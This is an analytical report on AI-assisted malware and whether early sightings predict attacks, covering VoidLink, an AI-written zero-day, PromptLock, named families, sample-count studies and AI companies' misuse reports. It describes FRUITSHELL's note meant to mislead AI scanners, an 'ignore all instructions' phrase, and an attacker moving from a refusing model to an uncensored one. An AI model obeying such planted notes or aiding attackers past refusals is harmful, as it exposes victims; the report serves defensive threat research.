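Sysdig's and Downing's observations overlap because both examined closely related files from one project. Elastic had different material, but it had also read Check Point's second report and knew what it might find. Each sign is also less informative the more often it appears in human work. A beginner who copies from tutorials will also write too many comments, and a team with a strict style guide will produce very uniform code. The missing phase and the abandoned approaches are stronger evidence, though a disorganised programmer's code could show both.

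Compiling source code removes its comments, so analysts have to rely on leftovers such as debugging messages. A script normally reaches the victim as readable text, and its comments survive unless the attacker deletes them. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from an intrusion on 3 June, titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". (AD is Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users and computers on a network.) The script still contained a made-up server name, tried several methods for the same task and used far more colour in its output than necessary. The attacker had used it to map the victim's network, so a script this clumsy isn't necessarily just an experiment.

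### Google's zero-day

The exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on 11 May 2026 was such a script, written in Python. It targeted a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web browser. The script bypassed two-factor authentication, which asks a user for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. An attacker still needed a valid username and password.

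This requirement makes the flaw less dangerous than one that lets anyone in, because an attacker would first need many stolen passwords to exploit it on a large scale. But attackers often have them. UAT-9921 and the intruder in the Huntress case both used stolen credentials to enter servers. Two-factor authentication exists largely to protect people whose passwords have leaked, and this exploit removed that protection.

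Google's evidence of AI authorship comes from the script itself, which had long explanatory notes like those in teaching material, detailed help menus and tidy colour codes, all in a textbook style. The script also gave the flaw a severity score, on the standard 0-to-10 CVSS scale, that Google believes a model invented. The neat layout and help menus are weak evidence because careful programmers write that way too, but the score is harder to explain. The flaw was still secret, so there was no published score to copy, and a criminal has little reason to rate an exploit that only a few partners will ever see. Together, these features make it very likely that a model wrote much of the script.

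They are much weaker evidence of who found the flaw. Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model "to support the discovery and weaponization" of the vulnerability. An illustration caption in Google's report describes AI as identifying the flaw, but the summary at the top describes only an exploit developed with AI. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, which draws on an interview with Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, reports that Google was fairly confident the group had used AI in a meaningful way throughout but had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the vulnerability.

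The accounts are compatible if "support" covers a person who had already noticed something odd and asked a model to examine it. Google's argument for a larger role rests on the type of flaw. A programmer had written an exception into the login process that trusted something it should not have. Nothing crashed, so automated tools that look for crashes or common coding errors would probably have missed it. Language models are good at spotting contradictions between what a program should do and what it does. Google also knew that AI can find zero-days, because its own agent, Big Sleep, had found one in late 2024. But people also find such flaws by reading code, so the argument shows only that a model could have found this one, and CyberScoop's "undetermined" is the safer description.

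Any forecast of future attacks depends on whether a person or the model found the flaw. If a person found it and the model wrote the script, AI saved a competent criminal perhaps some hours of work. If the model found it, criminals have a new source of zero-days, and the number of future attacks depends much less on how many people skilled at finding flaws they can recruit.

### Why no mass attack followed

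Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. It had told the software's maker, which issued a patch. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) soon gave another explanation, that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with successful use. Notebookcheck also mentioned the errors, and quoted The Register, a technology site, as saying this still seemed to be "the clumsy early phase". The outlets may have relied on the same briefing, so their agreement is weak evidence. Google's description of the case does not mention the errors, and SiliconANGLE doesn't explain what they were.

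Both explanations could be true. A faulty exploit would have delayed the criminals, but anyone planning a campaign this large would presumably have tested the script and tried to fix it, as the attackers in Poland did with their data-wiping malware. A patch is more durable because it removes the flaw from every machine that receives it. The errors might therefore explain why no attack happened before Google found the exploit, and the patch might explain why none happened afterward. Nobody can observe what the group would have done without Google, so the evidence supports no claim stronger than "may have".

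It is also unclear whether the criminals had already tried the exploit. The phrase "interfered with successful use" could refer to failed attempts, or only to a judgement that the script would have failed. Google's summary is also ambiguous, because it mentions a group "using" the exploit and, in the next sentence, a plan to use it. A few failed attempts on real systems would count as deployment even if there were no victims.

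Outsiders can't resolve this, because Google did not identify the flaw, the administration tool or the criminals, or say how it had found the exploit. None of these details seems to have become public by early December 2026. There are good reasons for such secrecy, since details of a recently patched flaw help attackers who are looking for machines without the patch, and a description of Google's methods would help criminals avoid them. But it also means that nobody outside Google and the companies it works with can check the signs of AI authorship in the zero-day or look for earlier attacks. An administrator who read Google's report in May could not tell whether it concerned software on their own company's servers. By contrast, after Check Point published file fingerprints for VoidLink, Sysdig and Ontinue could examine the same software and reach their own conclusions.

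### What an analyst could infer on the day

On 13 January, an analyst could infer that somebody had nearly finished a capable tool for spying on cloud servers. The command-and-control server and the operator's web page already worked, and the developers were improving the samples quickly, which suggested that they intended the tool for real use. This evidence justified searching Linux servers for the files that Check Point had listed, but not concluding that VoidLink had no victims. Anyone who forecast that day that VoidLink would be used within six months would now have to decide whether attacks with version 1.0 count as use.

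The 20 January report changed expectations about similar tools more than it changed the understanding of VoidLink itself. If one capable person with a commercial AI assistant could do the work, many more people could build something similar than the few well-funded teams that seemed likely a week earlier. The Talos report didn't weaken this inference about who could build such tools, which would be the same whether or not VoidLink ever reached a victim. Its strength depends on how much the original codebase contributed and how skilled the developer was. Check Point described AI as amplifying developers who were already capable, and nothing in the files suggested that beginners could build equally good tools.

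On 10 February, an analyst could now consider it very likely that attackers were using some form of VoidLink, though the red-team exercise was the main reason for doubt. The report was weaker evidence that an AI-built framework had been used against real victims. A careful analyst would have needed separate estimates for the two versions, and only the estimate for version 1.0 had direct evidence behind it.

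The zero-day revealed more about intent on its first day than VoidLink had in a month. Google had seen criminals planning a mass attack together, and Hultquist said the group had a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". An analyst could reasonably expect the group to attempt another campaign with a different flaw. But the danger from this exploit was already falling when the report came out, because a patch was available.

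Hultquist called the case "probably the tip of the iceberg", and there is a sound argument for this. *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, points out that Google recognised the exploit as AI-made because the code carried obvious signs. A criminal who deletes the comments and the invented score will leave much less to recognise, so there are probably more cases than the known ones. But the argument gives no idea whether there are two others or two hundred. Nor is the case evidence that mass attacks will become more common, since this group was already carrying them out before anyone caught it with an AI-built exploit.

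## Prototypes and counts of AI malware samples

VoidLink and Google's zero-day were unusually advanced. Much of the AI-related malware in public collections is cruder, and some of it was never meant for attacks. PromptLock is the best-known example.

On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment. PromptLock contained written instructions for a freely available OpenAI model, which wrote new scripts each time the program ran. The scripts searched the computer's files, copied some off it and encrypted data. ESET found versions for Windows and Linux on VirusTotal.

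The files came from researchers at New York University. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded its prototype during final testing. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers had not clearly marked the prototype as academic work. ESET knew nothing about the code's origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

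Accounts of the correction's timing differ slightly. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of the ransomware's origin two days after its announcement. ESET dates the update to its blog post 3 September, a week after the announcement, but may have taken a few days to write it. In the update, ESET says the samples closely resemble the university's prototype and maintains its claim to have found the first AI-powered ransomware.

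ESET made a smaller mistake than the coverage suggested. Its announcement called PromptLock a proof of concept, and its blog post said nobody had spotted the program in actual attacks. Yet iTnews later wrote that ESET had mistaken the files for working ransomware made by malicious actors, and CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed to find it "in the wild". Many readers seem to have assumed that a file on VirusTotal came from an attack. The word "first" probably also distracted from the caveat. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* criticizes security vendors for rushing to present narrow proofs of concept as the first AI attacks.

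The find did not signal a coming attack with this particular code, because its owners did not intend to attack anyone. It was also weak evidence about what criminals were doing, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a university team would have uploaded its prototype whether or not a gang was building something similar.

In the team's tests, which iTnews summarises, AI models correctly flagged between 63% and 96% of sensitive files, depending on the type of system. A complete run cost about $0.70 at commercial prices. But *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the team's paper, notes that the prototype could not stay on a computer long term, spread to others on the network or use advanced techniques to avoid detection. Ransomware gangs usually need all of these abilities, so the experiment established that the central idea works but left much of the criminals' engineering undone.

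### Eight named families

Researchers group malware files into families based on shared code and name each family. The table lists eight families that use AI or try to interfere with it. Google gave most of the names in capitals.

| Family and its connection with AI | Found | Status when reported | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG: asks a model for commands to run | July 2025 | In real attacks, so no early warning | Used |
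| QUIETVAULT: uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for passwords and keys | 2025, reported in November | In real attacks, so no early warning | Used |
| FRUITSHELL: contains text meant to mislead AI scanners | 2025, reported in November | In real attacks, so no early warning | Used, and others have copied the text |
| PROMPTFLUX: asks Gemini to rewrite its code | June 2025 | Experimental | No confirmed use |
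| HONESTCUE: asks Gemini for the code of its next stage | September 2025 | Apparently in testing | No confirmed use |
| MalTerminal: asks GPT-4 to write malicious code | 2025, reported in September | No evidence of use | No confirmed use |
| PROMPTSPY: asks Gemini how to operate a phone | February 2026 | Absent from ESET's telemetry | No confirmed use |
| CLOSEDQUORUM: asks several models to choose its next action | 2026, reported in September | No confirmed use | No confirmed use |

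The first three came to light because attackers were already using them, so the reports came too late to warn the first victims. Markovic (2026) recounts in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported LAMEHUG in the wild in July 2025. Larsen, a member of Google's threat intelligence team, writes in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that the Russian military intelligence group APT28 used the same malware in live operations.

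Researchers found the other five before any known use, and none seems to have a publicly confirmed victim. So far these prototypes have been poor warnings of attacks, but five cases can't establish much. If each had a 45% chance of reaching a known victim, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Victims could also still appear, and the cases have been followed for very different periods. PROMPTFLUX has gone about 18 months without a reported victim, and CLOSEDQUORUM less than three months. Google said it had disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, which may have prevented its use.

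MalTerminal may have existed for almost two years before researchers described it. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, reported it in September 2025, but the code relied on an interface that OpenAI had retired in November 2023, so somebody had probably written it before then. If that dating is right, Markovic's description of LAMEHUG as the earliest known AI-integrated malware is true only of malware with confirmed use. An attack in 2023 could easily have left no surviving records.

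CLOSEDQUORUM offers more evidence of intent than the other prototypes. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco Talos, describes it as a Windows program intended to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Up to four commercial models vote on its next step, so it needs no human operator or attacker-run command server. Traces in the file led Fetterman to its developer's posts on criminal forums about carding, the trade in stolen payment-card data. The developer was spending time among possible customers, unlike the academics who wrote PromptLock.

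Whether CLOSEDQUORUM works is less certain. The public version had placeholders instead of keys to the AI services, so Fetterman never saw the whole system run. Earlier development builds show that the author had a way to insert real keys. The tool may have been unfinished, or each user may have been expected to supply their own keys. An analyst could reasonably think the developer is likely to attempt a crime but doubt that it will involve this program.

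### Twelve samples out of 405

Named families are only the cases that someone chose to write about. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined a larger collection to find out how much of it had reached real computers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 files with distinct fingerprints from VirusTotal, published research and WildFire, the company's own service for analysing suspicious files.

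Any file qualified if AI was part of how the malware worked, reached victims or presented itself. The collection therefore included ransomware controlled by a language model, malware whose code a model had written, and programs that secretly mined cryptocurrency under a file name containing "ChatGPT".

Unit 42 then looked for the same files in its telemetry. Twelve of the 405, or 3.0%, had appeared on customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025, and all twelve had triggered alerts. The company also found about 15 to 20 of the samples, or roughly 4%, among files that its firewalls and security software had forwarded to WildFire between June 2024 and June 2025. It reports that its products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer.

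The twelve files belonged to five families. Eight were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe an AI model helped write. Unit 42 mentions seven versions in its text but lists fingerprints for eight, and only eight brings the total to twelve. The other four files were a fake recipe application, a fake Dropbox installer that delivered a backdoor, a program that steals information, and a file posing as part of a Chinese antivirus product.

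For 12 out of 405, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.7% to 5.1%, using a standard method called the Wilson interval. This method treats the files as independent draws from a larger pool of similar files, and it covers only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of them. Eight versions of one program are hardly independent, so the true uncertainty is greater, even without considering what the figure measures.

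Criminals did not write most of the files, which is the main reason the 3.0% is not the chance that a criminal's AI tool will be used. Unit 42 says the largest group among the remaining samples was proofs of concept and research code. Many were set up to attack only the machine they ran on or a private network, and many had been uploaded only once, by a research organisation. Some demanded ransom at an address from which nobody could recover the money. Another group came from companies testing their own defences, often by uploading the same file repeatedly during office hours.

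Removing such files could change the rate a great deal. If, hypothetically, 300 of the 405 came from researchers and testers and none of these was among the twelve, then 12 of the remaining 105 files, or 11%, would have been seen on customers' computers. Unit 42 does not give the size of each group, so nobody can calculate the real figure from its report.

Counting files also gives extra weight to developers who make many versions. In six days in January 2025, FunkSec's developer produced the versions that Unit 42 describes, which account for eight of the twelve. PromptLock would have the opposite effect, because ESET published seven fingerprints for it, so a single academic project could add seven unused samples to a count. A rate by family would be more useful, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many families the 405 files represent. The rate would be 5% if there were 100 families and 12.5% if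 there were 40.

A search by fingerprint finds only identical files. An attacker who changes a single character and compiles the program again gets a new fingerprint, so the search will miss the new version on a victim's computer even if the old one is in the collection. This matters more if AI makes new versions easy to produce, as Unit 42 thinks it did for FunkSec.

Palo Alto Networks' customers aren't a random sample of possible victims either. They pay for protection, and attackers may prefer people who don't. Unit 42's third group, for example, is ordinary malware disguised with AI companies' names. Unit 42 calls it a real threat to the people who download it, yet lists it among the samples that never appeared in the company's production telemetry. Its statement that about 97% of samples "exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal" is therefore too strong, because Unit 42 showed only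 that they were absent from one company's records.

Another difficulty is that Unit 42 published the study in August 2026 but searched customers' computers only up to June 2025, and it gives no dates for its 405 samples. Any file created after June 2025 could not appear in those records, however widely attackers used it. The collection may well contain such files, because PromptLock, which has an unusable ransom address, closely fits Unit 42's description of research ransomware and became public two months after the records end. To forecast attacks, researchers need to find a tool first and search for victims afterwards.

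The study also provides little evidence about malware that queries a model while it runs. Unit 42 describes none of the twelve as doing this. If 50 of the 405 did, none of those 50 being among the twelve would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. If only ten did, the upper limit would be 26%.

Even with these problems, the study supports treating another AI-related file on VirusTotal as a common prototype. If nothing else is known about the file, it should hardly raise the estimated chance of an attack.

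### Two ways of searching for traces of AI

Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN, a research toolkit presented the same day in *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026). CAIRN searches the information that services such as VirusTotal have already extracted from a file, using up to 24 filters for traces such as prompts, addresses of AI services and the beginnings of access keys. It doesn't download or run malware.

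CAIRN then sorts the results into three tiers. Files in the first tier contain something related to AI. Files in the second contain a combination of traces that suggests the malware makes practical use of AI. The third is for confirmed, named families. The tiers help separate programs that only mention a model from those that depend on one, but a file can be in the third tier even if it never reached a victim.

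Fetterman also defines AI-integrated malware more broadly than this report does, including malware that targets AI systems as well as malware that uses them. FRUITSHELL qualifies because it contains a short note addressed to any AI model that examines it, although it never queries a model itself. Adding CAIRN's results to another researcher's count of malware that queries models would therefore combine counts of different things.

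Copies of the note in FRUITSHELL give a rare measurement of how quickly a technique spreads. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that the note appeared word for word in nine other scripts within 15 months of FRUITSHELL's first upload to VirusTotal. The nine scripts came from at least four people or groups, and none was a version of FRUITSHELL. Markovic gives the interval as within 12 months, but counts from the technique's first confirmed use in the wild, so the two figures don't conflict.

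Talos traced the technique to a red-team instructor, so the text seems to have originated in authorised testing. An analyst who noticed it early could have correctly predicted that others would copy it, whatever happened to FRUITSHELL itself.

Other techniques may not spread as quickly. Copying CLOSEDQUORUM's voting system would take some skill, unlike copying two lines of text. Fetterman also chose a technique that had spread, and there is no matching count of techniques that nobody copied. However, the count of nine is a minimum, because a search for identical wording misses anyone who rephrased the note. Popularity also doesn't prove that a technique works. In Fetterman's tests, the best methods of this type influenced the AI's verdict in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time.

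The security company Arctic Wolf searched on a much larger scale. Between February 2025 and February 2026, 22,331 files in several malware collections matched its rules for signs of AI. Some rules detected habits of language models, such as tutorial-style comments, numbered tasks and emoji. Others detected code that contacts an AI service while the program runs, and about 8% of the files had such code. That would be nearly 1,800 files, far more than the few families in the table, though many may be versions of the same programs. Arctic Wolf says most of this use of AI was still primitive, such as generating names or messages.

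Only 1.4% of the files, roughly 310, were linked to known targeted attacks or to groups the company already tracked. This is similar to Unit 42's 3.0%, but the two percentages measure different things.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Main result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 405 files with any connection to AI | Customers' records to June 2025 | 3.0% on customers' computers | Use elsewhere, later or in altered form |
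| Arctic Wolf | 22,331 files with signs of AI | February 2025 to February 2026 | 1.4% linked to known attackers or attacks | Whether anyone used the other 98.6% |
| Fetterman | 84 files in four families that try to mislead AI scanners | January 2025 to July 2026 | Nine unrelated scripts copied one technique | How often other techniques spread |

Arctic Wolf's percentage mainly shows how rarely researchers can connect an AI-assisted file with somebody they recognise. It doesn't measure how often these tools are used, because an unknown developer can still attack people and a known group can abandon a tool.

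Some of the files could not have harmed anyone. Arctic Wolf found programs that tried to load a well-known Windows hacking tool as if it were a Python library and crashed before doing anything malicious. Another file was labeled a rootkit, but bugs prevented it from hiding anything, though it could still spread between servers. The company interprets the failures as signs that people are learning, because a beginner can keep asking a model for corrections until the code works. This is plausible, but a collection of files rarely shows whether the same person later succeeded.

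Arctic Wolf also reports that when it collected the files, signature-based antivirus software, which looks for known patterns, had not flagged 39% of them. The company suggests that whoever wrote these files was evading detection or building something new. But antivirus software would also leave broken or harmless files unflagged, and rules that look for emoji and chatty comments will presumably match some of those, so part of the 39% may be false alarms.

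### Are the most capable developers missing?

These counts would be misleading if the most dangerous developers rarely appeared in them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) argues that most of the visible evidence comes from criminal forums, where people ask models for malware much as they would type a search query. According to Check Point, more capable people, who combine expertise with disciplined work, leave far fewer traces there.

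The argument concerns forums, but it could also apply to malware collections. VoidLink supports it, since Check Point recognised the extent of the AI's role only after the developer had left files exposed. So does Arctic Wolf's method. In a subset that its researchers examined by hand, more than half of the samples had file names beginning with "deepseek_", apparently because people had saved the output of DeepSeek's model without renaming it. The rules would probably miss malware from many developers who removed such traces first.

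But capable attackers do leave traces, since skilled programmers don't always clean up carefully. Investigators found AI-integrated malware from APT28, a state intelligence group. The files that Arctic Wolf studied closely included NyxStealer, a commercial password stealer that its developers had improved over six generations. Cisco Talos examined prompt records that attackers had left on computers and found evidence of both sophisticated users and novices with buggy malware.

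These examples disprove only an extreme version of the argument, in which researchers never find malware built by capable developers. Neither the examples nor the percentages can show how much of it is missing. Suppose capable developers build 10% of AI-assisted malware, but researchers are only a tenth as likely to find one of their files as anyone else's. Their files would then make up about 1.1% of the collection, the same share as if they built 1.1% of the malware and researchers found everyone's files equally often. Arctic Wolf's 1.4% is compatible with either situation.

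Check Point's argument also becomes hard to test if a lack of expert-made malware always counts as evidence for it. A collection full of clumsy malware might mean that the experts are hiding, or that few experts use AI in this way.

A count can understate the danger even when it includes the important file. In Unit 42's study, the fake recipe application was one of 405 samples and counted the same as a student's experiment, even though it reached more than 50 organisations and caused over 9,600 alerts. It reached them by tricking people into installing it, so its reach is little evidence of how well AI writes code. Estimating harm would still require counting each tool's victims as well as the tools.

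Some attackers may not need new malware. In November 2026, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* reported that attackers had used Cairn to break into real organisations. This Cairn is a publicly available system of AI agents for security testing and is unrelated to Talos's research toolkit. Unit 42 had concluded in August that malware authors had not yet managed to use AI to get past well-defended systems, but that conclusion was about malware samples and relied on customer records that ended in June 2025.

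*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed control panels for the same system that were probably linked to malicious activity. The panels showed how their operators chose targets and directed the agents. Many other exposed panels seemed to belong to legitimate red teams, so a panel alone was not enough to identify an attacker.

The people who left these panels open were not especially careful. They don't appear in sample counts because they used a public tool instead of new malware. So Check Point's explanation, that skilled people leave fewer traces, explains only part of what is missing from the counts.

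A better test would be for investigators to take a random sample of break-ins and look for AI-built tools or AI agents in each, whether or not anyone already suspected AI was involved. They would still miss some well-disguised AI code, and they would learn nothing about developers who had not yet attacked. But they could compare the skill of AI users in real break-ins with the skill visible in public collections, and so estimate how much those collections overrepresent beginners.

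## What AI companies see while attack tools are being written

AI companies can see some attack tool developers who don't show up in malware collections. When someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to write or repair a program, the company that runs the model receives the request, often with the broken code and an error message. The company may therefore have a record of a tool from before it first worked, well before any file reaches VirusTotal.

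The requests can also show what a tool is for. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware. One request was about code that would notify the developer whenever the malware reached a new victim, a feature with no obvious innocent use. OpenAI closed the accounts and wrote that it had caught the threat "in what looked like its early stages".

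The developer had already put the malware in a public code repository, disguised as a popular aiming aid for video games, and some copies had reached VirusTotal. OpenAI thought the malware was probably already active in the wild, though not widespread. Someone who asks an AI model to fix malware may therefore already have victims.

Many requests are more ambiguous. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users who worked on a remote-access program and tools for stealing passwords. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, and much of the code it did write also has legitimate uses. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because it had seen the users post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups, and the prompts alone might not have been enough to make that link.

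### Where the records stop

An AI company usually can't see what happens to a tool after the user copies the code out. OpenAI could not verify what the Russian-speaking users did elsewhere, so it doesn't know whether they attacked anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same limit for influence operations, which the company can see being prepared but not once they are live. But if attackers have a model carry out the intrusion itself, the company has a record of that too. Anthropic could therefore trace attackers' activity into victims' networks in several of its 2026 cases.

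AI companies also can't see work done with another company's model. OpenAI's case study *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking users who wrote phishing e-mails and malware with ChatGPT and looked into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the attackers OpenAI catches appear to use several models. Each company may then see only part of a project, and that part may look harmless. If attackers run a model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of what they did with it.

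An AI company can have a complete record of an attacker's prompts and still link them to the wrong person. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign using stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model. Anthropic received the hacktivist's prompts, but they were mixed with the traffic of the keys' real owners.

### Research that came before attacks

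In the last quarter of 2025, Google connected some activity on Gemini with later attacks. A group it calls UNC6418 used the model to look for particular e-mail addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6418 target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, used Gemini and other AI tools to collect details about individuals, including people in Pakistan. Google saw no direct attack from this research, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. The link between the AI use and the targeting is weaker here, because a group with a standing interest in Pakistan might well have chosen such targets without Gemini.

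UNC6418's research identified individual accounts, so it could have been used to warn each owner. But Google had seen a list of targets, not an attack tool, so the case doesn't show that writing code predicts attacks as well as researching targets does. Google describes the lead time only as "shortly." It disabled the group's assets but doesn't say whether it did so before the phishing began.

In other cases Google reported preparation but no later attack. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether proof-of-concept exploits worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought this gave APT45 a larger collection of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. APT27 was developing relay software that could pass traffic through three devices in a row. The software supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi units, so an intrusion could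 appear to come from an ordinary household.

The lack of a reported attack is weak evidence that neither APT45 nor APT27 used its work. Many attackers exploit the same published flaws, so an investigator may be unable to connect a break-in with APT45's prompts. APT27's software would run on the attackers' side, so a victim would see only the last relay. UNC6418's preparation was much easier to match to an attack because an e-mail address identifies a single target. The other two groups may therefore also have carried out attacks that were harder to trace to their preparation.

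### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's published cases mostly concern attackers who already had victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covered criminals who used AI coding agents for data extortion and others who sold AI-generated ransomware. It also covered a North Korean malware campaign that automated defences disrupted. Such defences may spare many victims, but a company that cuts a user off sooner learns less about what the user would have done.

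In November 2025 Anthropic reported GTG-1002, an espionage campaign linked to China. The attackers used Claude to automate large parts of the campaign, which targeted government agencies, technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers. They breached a small number of organisations, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025).

The discovery came too late to warn those victims, but an analyst could have correctly predicted from it that others would soon attack in the same way. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen this method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose the cases, so they are good evidence that the method spread but not of how common it has become.

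The time between building a tool and using it varied widely in the 2026 cases. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 set up AI agents to look for flaws in network devices around the clock and test exploits on copies of the devices in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. An AI company that sees such work early could warn the devices' makers. But the group was also trying to break into the same kinds of device at government organisations, and Anthropic does not say which exploits the group used there.

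The French-speaking hacktivist left much less time. In one session, this person used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The exploit worked against at least four sites. On another target, the hacktivist wrote a hidden backdoor on the spot after finding a way to upload it. When someone builds a tool in the middle of an attack, there is hardly any time to find it before it is used.

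### Midnight Blizzard

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic reported that a group had used AI at nearly every stage of its espionage, mostly against Ukrainian targets. Anthropic's attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard. The US government has tied Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

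The group's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product stopped flagging it, and the new version was ready for live operations. Anthropic could therefore have seen a particular build before any victim received it, even though the operation was already under way.

Other companies had noticed the operation before Anthropic reported it. The attackers had been compromising hotel and conference Wi-Fi since early May, according to the security company Anomali (2026), and Microsoft described the method publicly in July. ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malicious files, says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report. It received five builds of one component in 25 days, each with a different fingerprint.

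ReversingLabs compares the date of its own detection with the date Anthropic published, which doesn't show who knew first. Anthropic does not say when it first noticed the group, and it may have alerted authorities privately well before September. ReversingLabs also acknowledges that its data cannot show whether AI was involved in the five builds, and a programmer could produce one every five days by hand. If the two companies matched their records by fingerprint, they could measure how long each build took to get from Claude to a target.

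### Before or after first use

OpenAI has also matched accounts to attacks that other companies had already reported. At least one of the Chinese-speaking users' accounts was registered with an e-mail address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. Details of their code resembled malware that security companies had linked to a group called UTA0388. In a third *Cyber Operation* case study, OpenAI found overlaps between Korean-language accounts and attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions, but no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in those attacks.

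| Case | What the company saw | Before or after first use |
|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 (Google) | Search for accounts to target | Before; phishing followed |
| Temp.HEX (Google) | Research on people in Pakistan | Before attacks on similar targets |
| APT45 (Google) | Exploit testing | Unknown; no later use reported |
| APT27 (Google) | Relay software | Unknown; no later use reported |
| ScopeCreep (OpenAI) | Malware development | Probably after |
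| Russian-speaking criminals (OpenAI) | Tools for remote access and password theft | Unknown |
| UTA0388 (OpenAI) | Phishing and malware development | After the group's first known attacks |
| Korean-language accounts (OpenAI) | Phishing and malware development | Unknown; similar attacks already public |
| Data extortion, August 2025 (Anthropic) | Use of AI coding agents | After |
| Ransomware, August 2025 (Anthropic) | AI-generated ransomware | Already on sale |
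| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | AI-run espionage | After |
| GTG-10007 (Anthropic) | Exploits for network devices | Some perhaps before; attacks already under way |
| French-speaking hacktivist (Anthropic) | Website exploit and backdoor | After, with little or no interval |
| Midnight Blizzard (Anthropic) | Malware that AI agents kept rebuilding | After; perhaps before for some builds |

Only the UNC6418 and Temp.HEX cases clearly show preparation followed by an attack, and in both the preparation was research on targets. No case in the table has public documentation of a company seeing someone build a tool and later seeing that tool used in an attack.

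### Logs on attackers' own computers

Attackers sometimes expose records that an AI company would never see. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave logs of prompts on the user's computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that hackers had accidentally exposed some of these logs online, where Cisco's researchers found them. Cisco Talos published the resulting study, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, in August 2026.

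Talos read the prompts alongside any code, instructions and stolen data it could recover, and estimated how skilled each operator was. It sorted the activity into writing malware, running large-scale criminal operations and searching for vulnerabilities, then described selected cases. Talos calls the collection significant but doesn't say how many logs or operators it covers.

One computer's logs can cover several models. Talos saw a Spanish-speaking attacker switch from a model that refused to probe apps for weaknesses to an uncensored one that did it. The attacker's AI agent later copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. The first model's provider, looking only at its own records, might have counted the refusal as a success.

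The logs also include projects that had made little progress. One French-speaking operator had a list of 9,180 servers to attack and collected data from 54. Another person, who knew little about programming, had a model write software to flood websites with traffic. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but Talos reports no attack on a website. A Turkish-speaking operator planned a team of AI agents that would take orders through Telegram, but Talos found no evidence that it ever became operational.

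Talos concluded that an operator's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps. Novices made tools that technically worked, but they could hardly improve them. By contrast, the operators of a framework called Hephaestus had AI agents run whole break-ins unattended, and they compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Anthropic seems to disagree with Talos, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

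Both could be right if AI has improved everyone's results and skilled people still do better. But Anthropic selected notable cases, and a novice's failure is seldom notable, so its report probably makes novices look more capable than they are. Talos's study is better evidence here because it includes failures. However, Talos judged skill partly from the same logs that recorded the results, so a failed project can make its author look unskilled.

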